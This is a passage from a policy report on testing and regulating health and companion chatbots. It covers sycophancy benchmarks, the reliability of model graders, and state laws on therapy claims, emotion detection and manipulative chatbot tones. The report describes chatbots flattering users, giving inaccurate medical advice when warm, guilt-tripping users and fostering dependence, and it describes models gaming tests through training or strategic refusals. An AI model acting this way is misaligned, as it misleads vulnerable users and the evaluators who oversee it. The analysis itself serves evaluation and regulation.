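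A tester could run VERA-MH on warm and neutral versions of the same chatbot, but the test would miss the bad sertraline reply. The user in that example shows no sign of suicide risk, so the grader would mark the conversation "Not Relevant". HealthBench, a 2025 test of health conversations, covers much more of medicine. According to Belli and colleagues, it also uses a model to imitate clinicians' judgments, but it lacks VERA-MH's simulated users, who respond as the conversation develops. A tester could use HealthBench's health questions for the paired comparison but would have to add the tones, emotions and false beliefs.

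Sycophancy tests measure another part of the problem. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, in which each simulated user has a psychological vulnerability and steers the conversation towards an unstated goal. Graders score sycophancy from 1 to 10, where 10 means agreement or praise that causes high risk. *SIM-UT* (2026) presents a framework for testing triage chatbots. It cites two tests for medical questions, MedPRESS (the five-message pressure test described earlier) and SycoEval-EM, which simulates emergency care.

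*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) takes a different approach, which could catch one-sided answers that a fact-checker would pass. The researchers count a chatbot as sycophantic if it gives more reasons for what the user already leans towards than against it. A reply to a user who wants to stop sertraline would count if it gave three accurate reasons to stop and one to continue. The researchers also had a model rate flattery and agreement from 1 to 9, and on average both ratings showed sycophancy across 30 decision tasks. The tasks were not specifically about health. A medical version would need an expert to judge the right balance of reasons, because the evidence sometimes favours the user's view.

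### Can a model grade the answers?

Most of these tests use a language model as the grader, and its ratings can be badly wrong. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an early check in which the automated grader gave "Best Practice" in 88% of its ratings, while clinicians did so in only 46%. That grader would have rated many unsafe chatbots as excellent.

The developers rewrote the scoring guide as a sequence of narrow questions, and agreement improved. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, GPT-4o scored 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. These are good results for such a subjective task, but all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and the study used only ten invented users.

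High overall agreement between automated graders and clinicians can still hide the most important mistakes. Depending on the model, the graders caught 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians rated as potentially very harmful, missing roughly one in five. The clinicians' ratings were also an imperfect standard, because clinicians disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. In the most common disagreement, one saw best practice where another saw high potential for harm.

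GPT-4o's agreement score with the clinicians also varied with the chatbot being rated, from 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o to 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The samples were small, but the researchers had noticed in practice rounds that longer, more complicated replies were harder to rate consistently. If style affects the grader as well as the chatbot, a test of accuracy under different tones can give the wrong result. Suppose a grader catches 95% of Robin's errors when the answer is neutral and 80% when it is warm. It would count 57 errors instead of 60 in the neutral answers and 68 instead of 85 in the warm ones, and the measured gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.2.

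A regulator should therefore check how well an automated grader agrees with clinicians on each tone separately before relying on it. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), written at the FDA, warns that such graders may also give higher scores to longer answers or to answers from their own model. It recommends continued checks on the grader after approval, because its performance can drift and its errors carry over into the results. Bentley and colleagues suggest combining several graders and never using a model as the only grader of its own answers.

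### Objections

Tone is hard to define, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not agree on a single definition of warmth or sycophancy. But people can recognise big differences. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), raters scored deliberately sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, a very large gap. A regulator can also avoid defining the ideal tone by requiring the maker to test the voices it sells against a plain version. That works less well for a companion chatbot with only one personality, because someone has to invent the plain version.

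Makers can train a model to pass the test. Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to a well-known programming test cut the scores of 51 models by an average of 39.4%, which suggests that the models had learned the test better than they had learned to program. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, but the 100 users it simulates are public, so a maker could still train on them. Belli and colleagues also warn that companies could report only their best results. The FDA has raised secret questions and outside testers as options. These would prevent much of this, but the public could not check secret questions for mistakes.

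A warm chatbot can pass a tone-accuracy test if its answers stay correct, but coldness might be the easiest way to pass. Lonely or distressed people might then abandon the chatbot for something friendlier and less safe, so the test should score support as well, as VERA-MH does. Pulipaka and colleagues' prompt experiments showed that a chatbot can be both firm and warm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they say it is an open question whether this works. Tests with simulated users cannot show whether real people would leave a cold chatbot. The clinicians who checked VERA-MH found the way its simulated users communicated only somewhat realistic.

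A chatbot could improve its accuracy score by refusing questions it would get wrong. The Oxford team left refusals out of most of its accuracy results, which made sense for studying errors but would be risky in a pass-or-fail test. If Robin's warm version declined 50 questions, including 30 that it would have got wrong, its errors would drop from 85 to 55 and it would appear more accurate than the neutral version. The tester should report refusals separately and count unnecessary ones as failures. The test should also include some questions that call for urgent referral, so that a chatbot cannot do well by answering everything.

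The hardest objection to answer is that results go out of date whenever the maker edits the system prompt or the supplier updates the model. *Testing the Black Box* lists instability over time among five barriers to independent testing of health chatbots. If the grader and the simulated users run on commercial models, they may change too, so two tests a month apart might give different results even if the chatbot stayed the same.

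Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that one automated VERA-MH evaluation costs around $220 in computing, so a maker could afford to repeat it after every change to the model or the prompt. Clinicians would then need to check only a sample, concentrating on answers that changed from right to wrong. The tester should also regrade the same set of old conversations with known clinician ratings each time, to find out whether the chatbot or the grader has changed.

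## Which state laws limit what a chatbot may claim to be?

State legislatures have mostly begun by regulating what a chatbot calls itself, such as a psychologist, which is much easier to check than whether its warmth makes it less accurate. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening" and answers anxious or sad messages with reassurance. State laws deal fairly well with the name, which claims membership of a licensed profession, but hardly address the reassuring tone.

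The laws take three main approaches. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people, however a product is described. Tennessee and Idaho forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. California applies its existing rules on professional titles to AI. Nevada overlaps with both Illinois and Tennessee because it restricts claims and bans chatbots built to provide care.

The table compares three of these laws. Its Nevada and California entries come mainly from *Bill Analysis* (2026) by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists. The Nevada penalty comes from Lopopolo's *U.S. states are all over the map* (2026), an article for the business news site Quartz.

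| | Illinois HB 1806 | Nevada AB 406 | California AB 489 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | No AI provider may represent that a system is a therapist or can give professional mental health care, or program it to give such care | No AI system may use a protected health title, or wording that implies a licensed human is giving the care |
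| Who must comply | Any person or company, with extra limits on licensed professionals | AI providers, mental health clinicians and schools | Anyone who develops or deploys the system |
| What it leaves alone | Religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy | Clinicians' administrative use of AI, if they check the results | Titles that need no licence |
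| Penalty and enforcement | Up to $10,000 per violation, set by the Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $15,000 per violation | Licensing boards can seek injunctions and other remedies, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation |
| In force since | 1 August 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

### Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The Act bars companies from offering such services to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts them. It makes no exception for a chatbot that has passed a clinical trial or gained FDA authorisation.

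The Act also limits what licensed professionals may hand over to software, so putting one in charge of a therapy chatbot doesn't make the chatbot lawful. Professionals can use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, and for drafting treatment plans if they review and approve them. They need the client's written consent before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or interact directly with clients in "therapeutic communication".

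The definition of that phrase includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. The statute treats warmth as part of treatment, as do the clinical guidelines that Moore and colleagues reviewed. But the definition covers only communication in a clinical or professional setting, and the prohibition applies to the licensed professional. Lopopolo describes the prohibition as a limit on AI systems in general, which the text doesn't support. A consumer app with no clinician has to comply only with the general ban on offering therapy, which doesn't mention empathy.

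The department sets each fine after a hearing, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. A chatbot that persuaded someone to stop taking their medication could therefore lead to a larger fine than one that only advertised therapy. The Act does not specify whether a thousand conversations count as one violation or a thousand, which would determine whether the fine was large enough to matter to a large company.

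Rhode Island and Vermont have joined Illinois in banning AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) in Becker's Hospital Review.

### The ban on detecting emotions

Illinois also forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". The Act allows some uses of AI, such as writing a treatment plan, if a professional reviews the output, but it makes no such exception for detecting emotions.

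This rule matters for tone because software has to infer a person's mood before it can adapt to it. If a clinic gave its clients a chatbot that slowed down and spoke more gently when they seemed upset, its therapists would probably break the Act twice, by letting the software comfort clients and by letting it detect their emotions. A tool that never spoke to clients but marked a session transcript "client seems hopeless" would break only the rule on emotions. An appointment reminder that sounded equally friendly to everyone would break neither rule, because it wouldn't need to detect anyone's mood.

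The Act does not define "detect", so it is unclear how the rule applies to language models. A model given the message "I can't face another week of this" will usually respond to the despair in it, even if it has no feature built for recognising emotions and never records a label such as "sad". A regulator could read the rule as covering only explicit labels or scores. If the rule covered any response to mood, a clinician could hardly use a language model on clients' words.

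The rule could prevent some errors. In the Oxford experiments, the accuracy gap between warm and original models was widest when users were sad, so a chatbot that became warmer for sad users might do so when warmth was most likely to cause errors. But the Act also prevents software from using the same information about users' emotions to become more careful, for example by repeating a warning or alerting the therapist, and it has no exception for emergencies. New York, by contrast, requires companion chatbots to look for signs of self-harm, so a therapist in another state may be unable to use a feature that New York requires in companion apps.

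The prohibition covers only licensed professionals, so a company with no clinicians can let its wellness app track users' moods and adjust its voice to them, provided the app does not amount to therapy. Physicians, including psychiatrists, also seem to fall outside it, because the Act's list of licensed professionals omits them.

### Nevada, Tennessee and Idaho restrict the claim

Governor Joe Lombardo signed Nevada's AB 406 on 5 June 2025. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, the law bars an AI provider from representing that its system is a therapist, that it can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, or that users can get such care from it. The provider also may not program the system to make these claims. The law therefore covers the system prompt as well as advertising, so a company could not avoid it by keeping the claims off its website while giving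 the chatbot a therapist's name and backstory. Lopopolo adds that the ban includes implied claims.

The law also forbids programming a system to provide services within a mental health professional's scope of practice. A chatbot built to deliver a course of CBT for depression could break this rule without claiming to be a therapist. Because the rule depends on what the maker programmed, it could discourage some useful work. Training a general assistant to respond to depressed users the way a good clinician does might make it safer, but it would also give prosecutors evidence that the company had programmed the assistant to provide care.

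Nevada clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks and must independently check any report or data it produces. The law places similar limits on school staff. Lopopolo explains that they may use AI to schedule meetings or tidy up notes but may not give it a student's words and ask whether the student is in crisis. In practice, this resembles the Illinois ban on emotion detection.

As of April 2026, Tennessee (through SB 1580) and Idaho had just prohibited chatbots from representing themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, an update from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. A maker can easily comply with such a rule by changing the chatbot's persona and nothing else, so the rule does little about a chatbot that gives bad advice without claiming to be a professional.

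### California extends protected titles to software

California restricted who could use the titles and letters that signal a health care licence long before chatbots. AB 489 makes those restrictions enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the forbidden terms in its "advertising or functionality". Because the law covers functionality, a company cannot legally advertise a "supportive companion" that introduces itself as a psychologist once the user opens the app.

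AB 489 also prohibits any term, letter or phrase implying that care or advice comes from a licensed human being. A chatbot that called itself "an AI psychologist" might comply with this provision, since the phrase identifies it as software, but it would still be using a protected title. The law restricts some of a persona's backstory as well as its name, so a chatbot with no title could violate this provision by telling a user, "In my years of practice I've seen many clients like you."

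Each profession's licensing board enforces AB 489 for that profession. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a chatbot that began every conversation with "Psychologist here" could quickly accumulate violations. Still, CalMatters described the "Psychologist" character seven months after the law took effect.

One reason may be that the boards rely heavily on complaints. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences reported only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year, and the examples it listed all concerned therapists' own use of AI, such as writing notes with it against a client's wishes. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot psychologist has little reason to report it, so a board that wanted to find such products would have to look for them itself.

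### Three chatbots in three states

Three hypothetical chatbots show how much depends on the words a maker chooses. The first is a version of Robin, the chatbot from the earlier discussions, that is named "Dr Robin", gives a licence number and offers to treat depression. The second is "Robin, your wellness coach", which asks about childhood, reflects the user's feelings back and sets CBT exercises, but never uses the word "therapy". The third is a general assistant with no special persona, which a user asks for help with low mood.

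| | Illinois | Nevada | California (AB 489) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr Robin" | Breaks the law by offering therapy that no licensed person conducts | Breaks the law by its claim, and probably by its design | Breaks the law by its title and claimed licence |
| "Wellness coach" | Uncertain: the service may be therapy, but may also count as self-help | Uncertain: depends on what the maker programmed it to do | Probably lawful unless its wording implies a licensed human |
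| General assistant | Probably lawful, although the definition of therapy is broad | Probably lawful unless the maker presents it as a source of care | Lawful until it uses a protected title or implies a licensed human |

All three states can act against the maker of Dr Robin, and the cases would be fairly simple. An official could find the title and the licence number in a few screenshots, without judging whether any of the advice was bad.

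The wellness coach is much harder to classify. In Illinois its exercises look like a service to "improve" mental health, which would make them therapy. Read literally, though, that definition would also cover a meditation app. Much therefore depends on the exception for self-help, which covers "materials" and "resources" that don't purport to offer therapy. Those words fit a book or a video better than a program that questions the user for an hour and adapts to the answers. Lopopolo thinks Illinois does not restrict apps sold purely as self-help. If so, Robin's maker could probably stay in business there by advertising it purely as self-help.

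The coach could not rely on the exception for peer support, which Illinois defines as support from people who have themselves lived through mental illness or addiction. Software has no such experience, so the chatbot quoted earlier would not qualify for the exception by telling a user "I've lived pieces of this too."

In Nevada, the case could depend on the coach's system prompt. An instruction to "deliver a course of CBT for depression" would be good evidence that the maker programmed Robin to do a professional's work. An instruction to "be a kind listener" would be much weaker evidence, even if the resulting conversations were almost identical. In California, the coach has the best chance of falling outside AB 489, because a therapist's manner involves no protected title. Pausing, reflecting feelings and asking "How did that make you feel?" may persuade a user that the coach has clinical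 skill, but none of this is a claim to hold a licence.

A general-purpose assistant can make a claim that nobody wrote, which raises the question of who is responsible for it. If a user asks it to play a psychologist and it replies "As a licensed psychologist, I think...", the maker did not directly program that sentence. Under Nevada's law, it might be hard to treat the sentence as the provider's representation. California's law seems better suited because it covers the system's "functionality", and the system has used the forbidden words regardless of what the maker intended.

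### Why the published counts differ

Published counts of the states that ban AI therapy vary. Lopopolo counted two in July 2026, Illinois and Nevada. Ruder counted seven in November, adding Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. In April, MultiState mapped five states with enacted laws on therapy chatbots: Idaho, Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Utah. Moen's October survey found eighteen statutes in sixteen states.

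Timing explains part of this. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont were all missing from MultiState's April map.

The counts also cover different kinds of law. MultiState's map includes Utah, which allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and meet other conditions. Ruder calls Tennessee's law a ban, while Lopopolo mentions it only as a law against posing as a licensed professional. MultiState reports that Idaho passed a similar prohibition in the same week as Tennessee, but Ruder's seven states do not include Idaho, and Lopopolo mentions it only for a law protecting minors. None of the three counts includes California, perhaps because AB 489, which forbids many of the same claims, covers the health professions in general rather than therapy specifically.

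A therapy chatbot may therefore still be legal in a state that appears on a list of bans. Ruder's list leaves this unclear for Colorado and Maine because it groups them with both Illinois, which restricts the service itself, and Tennessee, whose rule concerns the claim. A company deciding where to launch Robin would need to know whether each law forbids the therapy, the title or both. If only the title is illegal, renaming the product might be enough.

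### SB 903 and the veto

California nearly went further in 2026. SB 903, by Senator Steve Padilla, began as a close copy of the Illinois Act. The April version barred anyone from offering psychotherapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducted it, listed "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" as psychotherapeutic communication, and prohibited using AI to detect emotions.

The legislature removed much of this before the final vote. The enrolled text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), no longer mentioned empathy or reassurance, and it excluded general wellness guidance from its definition of psychotherapeutic communication. For companion chatbots, it barred companies from advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy, including by saying the chatbot is a therapist. These changes moved the bill from the Illinois design towards Tennessee's, at least for consumer products.

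The final bill would also have let AI detect emotions with "review and approval by a licensed professional". A therapist could have used a tool to flag distress in a transcript, then checked the flag. The requirement seems harder to apply to a chatbot that changes its tone during a conversation, because nobody can approve each guess about the user's mood before the next reply. The bill did not make clear whether approving the system once in advance would have been enough.

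Two other changes addressed problems with the Illinois approach. The final bill let AI communicate directly with patients, without a professional's review, if the FDA had cleared or approved it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law. Admission to the FDA's TEMPO pilot would not have been enough, because the pilot does not require authorisation. The bill also exempted academic and nonprofit research conducted under the usual ethical rules.

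The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August and the Senate agreed by 40 to 0 the next day. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) confirms that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but GovBuddy notes that overrides are rare.

According to Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Governor Newsom objected that the bill's restrictions were too broad. One example he gave was the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions. Under the bill, software could give a patient a standard depression questionnaire and add up the score, but it could not use the score to judge how urgently the patient needed care. Newsom invited further work on protecting professional judgement without imposing all of the bill's requirements.

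The objections in this account concern how clinics use AI, not the proposed ban on companies calling a companion chatbot a therapist. That ban seems to have failed because it was in the same bill as the screening rules, and it might well fare better in a separate bill. AB 489 still covers protected titles. Newsom also signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing tasks reserved for licensed professionals and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' judgement.

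### Patient safety and access to care

Supporters of these laws regard therapy as medical care that should involve a qualified, accountable person. In a statement from the Illinois House Democrats (2025), state representative Barbara Hernandez compared a chatbot that imitates a therapist to a fake doctor who diagnoses serious stomach pain. The fake doctor would face serious consequences, and she argued that people with mental health problems deserve the same protection. Padilla's fact sheet for SB 903 adds that AI lacks a therapist's clinical judgement and legal and ethical responsibilities.

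The comparison works well for Dr Robin. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that serious concerns remain, despite recent legislation, about chatbots that claim to be licensed doctors and psychologists. Someone deceived by such a claim may trust bad advice or delay seeing a real clinician. The comparison is weaker for people who know they are talking to software and confide in it anyway, because a rule against false titles does not protect them. Illinois tries to protect them too by restricting the service itself, which makes the objection about access serious.

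The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) attributes the rapid growth in AI use for mental health partly to an overburdened care system. It also raises the concern that people rely too much on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight, some of which have been linked to tragic outcomes. Banning these chatbots would not shorten the wait for a therapist, so some users would get no help and others would ask a general assistant.

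A ban could move people from products designed for mental health to products that were not, such as general assistants, which probably remain lawful in all three states. A licensing board would have difficulty seeing this shift because it would happen in private conversations. RAND's national survey cannot show whether users in Illinois or Nevada switched after their states' laws took effect. To find out, researchers would need to compare those states with similar ones before and after the laws took effect.

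The objection assumes that purpose-built therapy chatbots are better than general assistants, but the evidence for this is thin. The Therabot trial tested a closely supervised service and did not compare it with a general assistant. An ordinary language model marketed as a therapist, with a soothing voice and no clinical staff, is not obviously safer than the assistant users already have.

But Illinois most clearly restricts services that are supervised like Therabot. A licensed professional there may not let AI conduct therapeutic communication, even if the professional reads all of it, and the Act has no exception for research. An unsupervised wellness coach that avoids the word "therapy" is more likely to be lawful. The final version of SB 903 would have reduced this problem in California by exempting FDA-cleared products and research.

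Rules that restrict only a chatbot's claims take much less away from users. Under AB 489, a company can keep offering the same conversations after it removes the false title.

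## Which laws govern how a chatbot treats an emotional user?

Several states now directly regulate how a chatbot responds to someone who is upset. For adults, their laws mostly require notices and crisis referrals. From 2027, New York, California, Washington and Oregon will also restrict behaviour such as flattery, guilt-tripping and claims to have feelings, but mainly when the user is under 18.

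### Utah allows therapy chatbots on conditions

Utah lets companies offer something close to an AI therapist. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), known as HB 452, took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers generative AI that holds conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist, but only if the supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. A chatbot called "Robin the wellness coach" could therefore fall under the law even if it never uses the word "therapy".

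The law does not cover apps that only provide scripted output, such as guided meditations. The original Tessa would have been exempt, but the later version, which could generate answers, probably would not have been.

A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, whenever a user asks, and at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for more than seven days. The most attached users could therefore get the fewest reminders, because someone who talks to the chatbot every day and never asks may see the notice only once.

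The supplier may not sell users' health information or anything they type. It may share health information only in limited cases, such as with a contractor that helps run the chatbot. The supplier must clearly label advertisements inside a conversation and may not use a user's messages to choose or tailor them. If someone says they can't sleep, the chatbot can suggest seeing a doctor, but the supplier can't use that message to pick an advertisement for sleeping aids. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

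Suppliers can also earn a legal defence by filing a written policy with the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The policy must state what the chatbot is for and what it can and cannot do, and describe fifteen procedures. These include:

- involving licensed therapists in development and review
- testing before release and regularly afterwards
- identifying foreseeable harm and letting users report it
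- responding in real time to an acute risk of physical harm
- reviewing safety, accuracy and efficacy regularly
- putting users' mental health ahead of "engagement metrics or profit"

No item mentions tone, persona or sycophancy. The engagement item comes closest, because a supplier that trained its chatbot on users' approval, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 episode, might struggle to show that it had put users' health first. The testing item sets the standard described earlier, a comparison with a licensed therapist, but the supplier has to file only a description of its procedures, not the results.

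The defence is also limited to accusations that the supplier broke Utah's rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct in licensed occupations. A supplier that skips the AI notice or sells users' messages can still be fined, however good its policy is. To use the defence, the supplier must also have followed the policy at the time of the alleged violation and kept records, including on the underlying models and training data.

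### Companion chatbot laws in New York and California

New York's first companion chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A product must do all three to qualify.

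In New York, the operator of an AI companion must tell every user, adult or child, that they are not communicating with a human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) prohibits offering a companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service.

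California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, has a broader definition. It covers AI that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The operator has to disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell the user that the chatbot is artificial, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit material.

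California also requires a crisis protocol. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and describe their protocols. The number alone will be hard to interpret, because an operator whose chatbot sends every sad user to a hotline will report more referrals than one whose chatbot refers only those in real danger. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

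Whether a wellbeing app falls under these laws depends more on its features than its label. Suppose Robin greets a user each morning with "How did you sleep, and are you still worried about your sister?" That greeting draws on an earlier conversation, asks an unprompted emotional question and continues a personal dialogue. Robin would be an AI companion under New York law if its maker designed it to simulate a relationship. Without the unprompted questions, it would no longer meet New York's definition but would probably still meet California's. An app that only plays breathing exercises would meet neither.

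It is less clear whether these laws cover general assistants. New York's law excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical help. California's law has no exclusion that clearly fits a product with many uses. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the California law's definition may cover tutors and assistants even if companionship is not their main function.

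Neither law places many limits on what a chatbot can say to an adult between the required notices. A companion chatbot could tell an adult every evening that it would be lost without them and still comply, as long as it gave those notices and had a working crisis protocol.

### Do "I am an AI" reminders help?

The most common of these rules requires chatbots to remind users that they are talking to AI. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve states with companion chatbot laws by 1 September required operators to disclose this. But there is little direct evidence that repeating the disclosure reduces users' attachment to the chatbot.

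Some users may believe that a person is typing, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human can correct them. Such notices can do much less for people who know they are talking to software and feel attached anyway. The research on sycophancy warnings that Manoranjan and colleagues cite also counts against relying on them, but it is only indirect evidence about notices of this kind.

The rest of the conversation may also undermine the notice. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus told Washington legislators that chatbots' most powerful manipulative technique is to refer to themselves in the first person, and that a notice every three hours cannot counter it. This is one witness's opinion, but in three hours a user might read hundreds of messages beginning "I feel" or "I understand" and only one notice that the chatbot is not a person.

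Many users will never reach the three-hour mark that triggers a reminder. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes every night could still become very attached. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would partly address this by counting an interaction as continuous even if the user pauses temporarily or switches to another conversation thread. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft would also keep the AI label on screen throughout.

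Reminders might even harm some lonely people. A user who has just confided something painful could take "you are not talking to a human" as a rejection, or feel more alone. This is plausible but unproven, and the timing and wording probably matter. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning lonely users to no reminders, plain reminders, or reminders that also suggest contacting a friend, then measuring loneliness, time spent with the chatbot and contact with other people. For now, states have little evidence to help them choose between reminders every hour and every three hours.

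### New limits on flattery, guilt and dependence

The 2026 laws go further by restricting what the chatbot says. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), in the version the House passed, includes a finding that companion chatbots are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy". Legislators treated an emotional manner as a risk in itself.

The table gives the words that come closest to regulating tone.

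| Law | Some of the operative words | Whom they protect | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051-B | "flattery or sycophancy"; "emotional appeals" | Minors, and users whose age the operator has not checked | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | Minors, or everyone if the operator does not determine ages | 1 July 2027 |
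| Washington HB 2225 | "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Minors | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" | Minors | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | "simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports" | Minors | 2027 |

Washington lists eight manipulative techniques, including expressing loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, encouraging the user to rely only on the chatbot, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Adults get one protection of this kind, which requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user.

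The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has similar but shorter provisions. It restricts statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user", such as the chatbot saying it needs the child, and claims to be sentient or human. It addresses encouraging the child to need the chatbot only indirectly, by limiting rewards and affirmations meant to prolong use. The law exempts software used solely to support patient care in a facility, so it could exclude a hospital's chatbot but cover a similar app used at home.

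California's SB 1119, one of the audit bills mentioned earlier, became law on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. The law lists 14 chatbot behaviours that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent when the user is a child (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). These include flattery, claiming to be "capable of emotion", claiming a special understanding of the child, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

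Another of the 14 is trying to diagnose or treat a child's health, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot as a device for that purpose and federal health privacy law also covers it. Few if any companion chatbots could qualify for this exception today.

From July 2027, SB 1119 also requires operators to assess the risks to children before launching a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, describe their methods, and take measures to reduce the risks they find. The assessment must consider harms including foreseeable physical injury and severe psychological harm, so a tone-accuracy test would fit well, but the law does not name one. It is unclear whether a new system prompt that makes a chatbot friendlier would "materially" change its performance and trigger a new assessment.

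Independent audits start by 2029 and generally recur every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, and that probably includes most makers of specialist wellbeing apps.

SB 1119 may also leave a gap in protections for minors in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors without delaying the deletion, but its replacement duties only start on 1 July. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January, as is usual in California, neither law will require operators to give children break reminders during those six months.

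New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is the broadest. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in conversation, with exceptions for narrow business uses. It would normally cover general assistants and wellness apps as well as companions. The twelve banned features include personal opinions, claims to be alive, any implied personal or professional relationship, and outputs that promote disordered eating. Tessa's advice to run a large daily calorie deficit would likely count as promoting disordered eating if the user were a teenager.

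Some of these bans could make users less safe. One prohibits unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response, and another prohibits using information about a user's health or wellbeing from an earlier session. Suppose a 15-year-old mentions on Monday that life feels pointless, and on Tuesday says they have given their dog away. It would be safer for the chatbot to connect the two messages and ask about suicidal thoughts, but its maker might fear that this breaks the law. California avoids part of this problem because its default limit on memory for children does not apply to information needed for the child's safety.

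### Adults and federal bills

Adults can gain some protection from these laws, depending on how companies check ages. In New York, the restrictions apply until the operator determines that a user is not a minor, and the user's word is not enough. An adult who refuses an age check should therefore get a less flattering chatbot than one who passes it. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone.

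Once a company has verified that a user is an adult, it is still allowed to let its chatbot flatter them. But the evidence does not suggest that sycophancy is dangerous only to minors. Joe Riley, who refused cancer treatment after relying on a chatbot, was elderly, and the medical sycophancy tests described earlier were not specifically about children. Legislators may have focused on minors because the case for protecting them is easier to make, but the resulting laws leave out most users of health chatbots.

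Congress has not enacted an equivalent. The CHAT Act's broad definition, quoted earlier, could cover some wellbeing products based on what they do in conversation, but the act is still a bill. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI while state legislatures had many proposals.

### Proving a breach from a transcript

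The assessments assume that Robin counts as a companion chatbot in all four states and sends these messages to a 16-year-old after the new laws take effect. No court has yet applied these laws, so the assessments are interpretations of the statutes.

| Robin's message | New York | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
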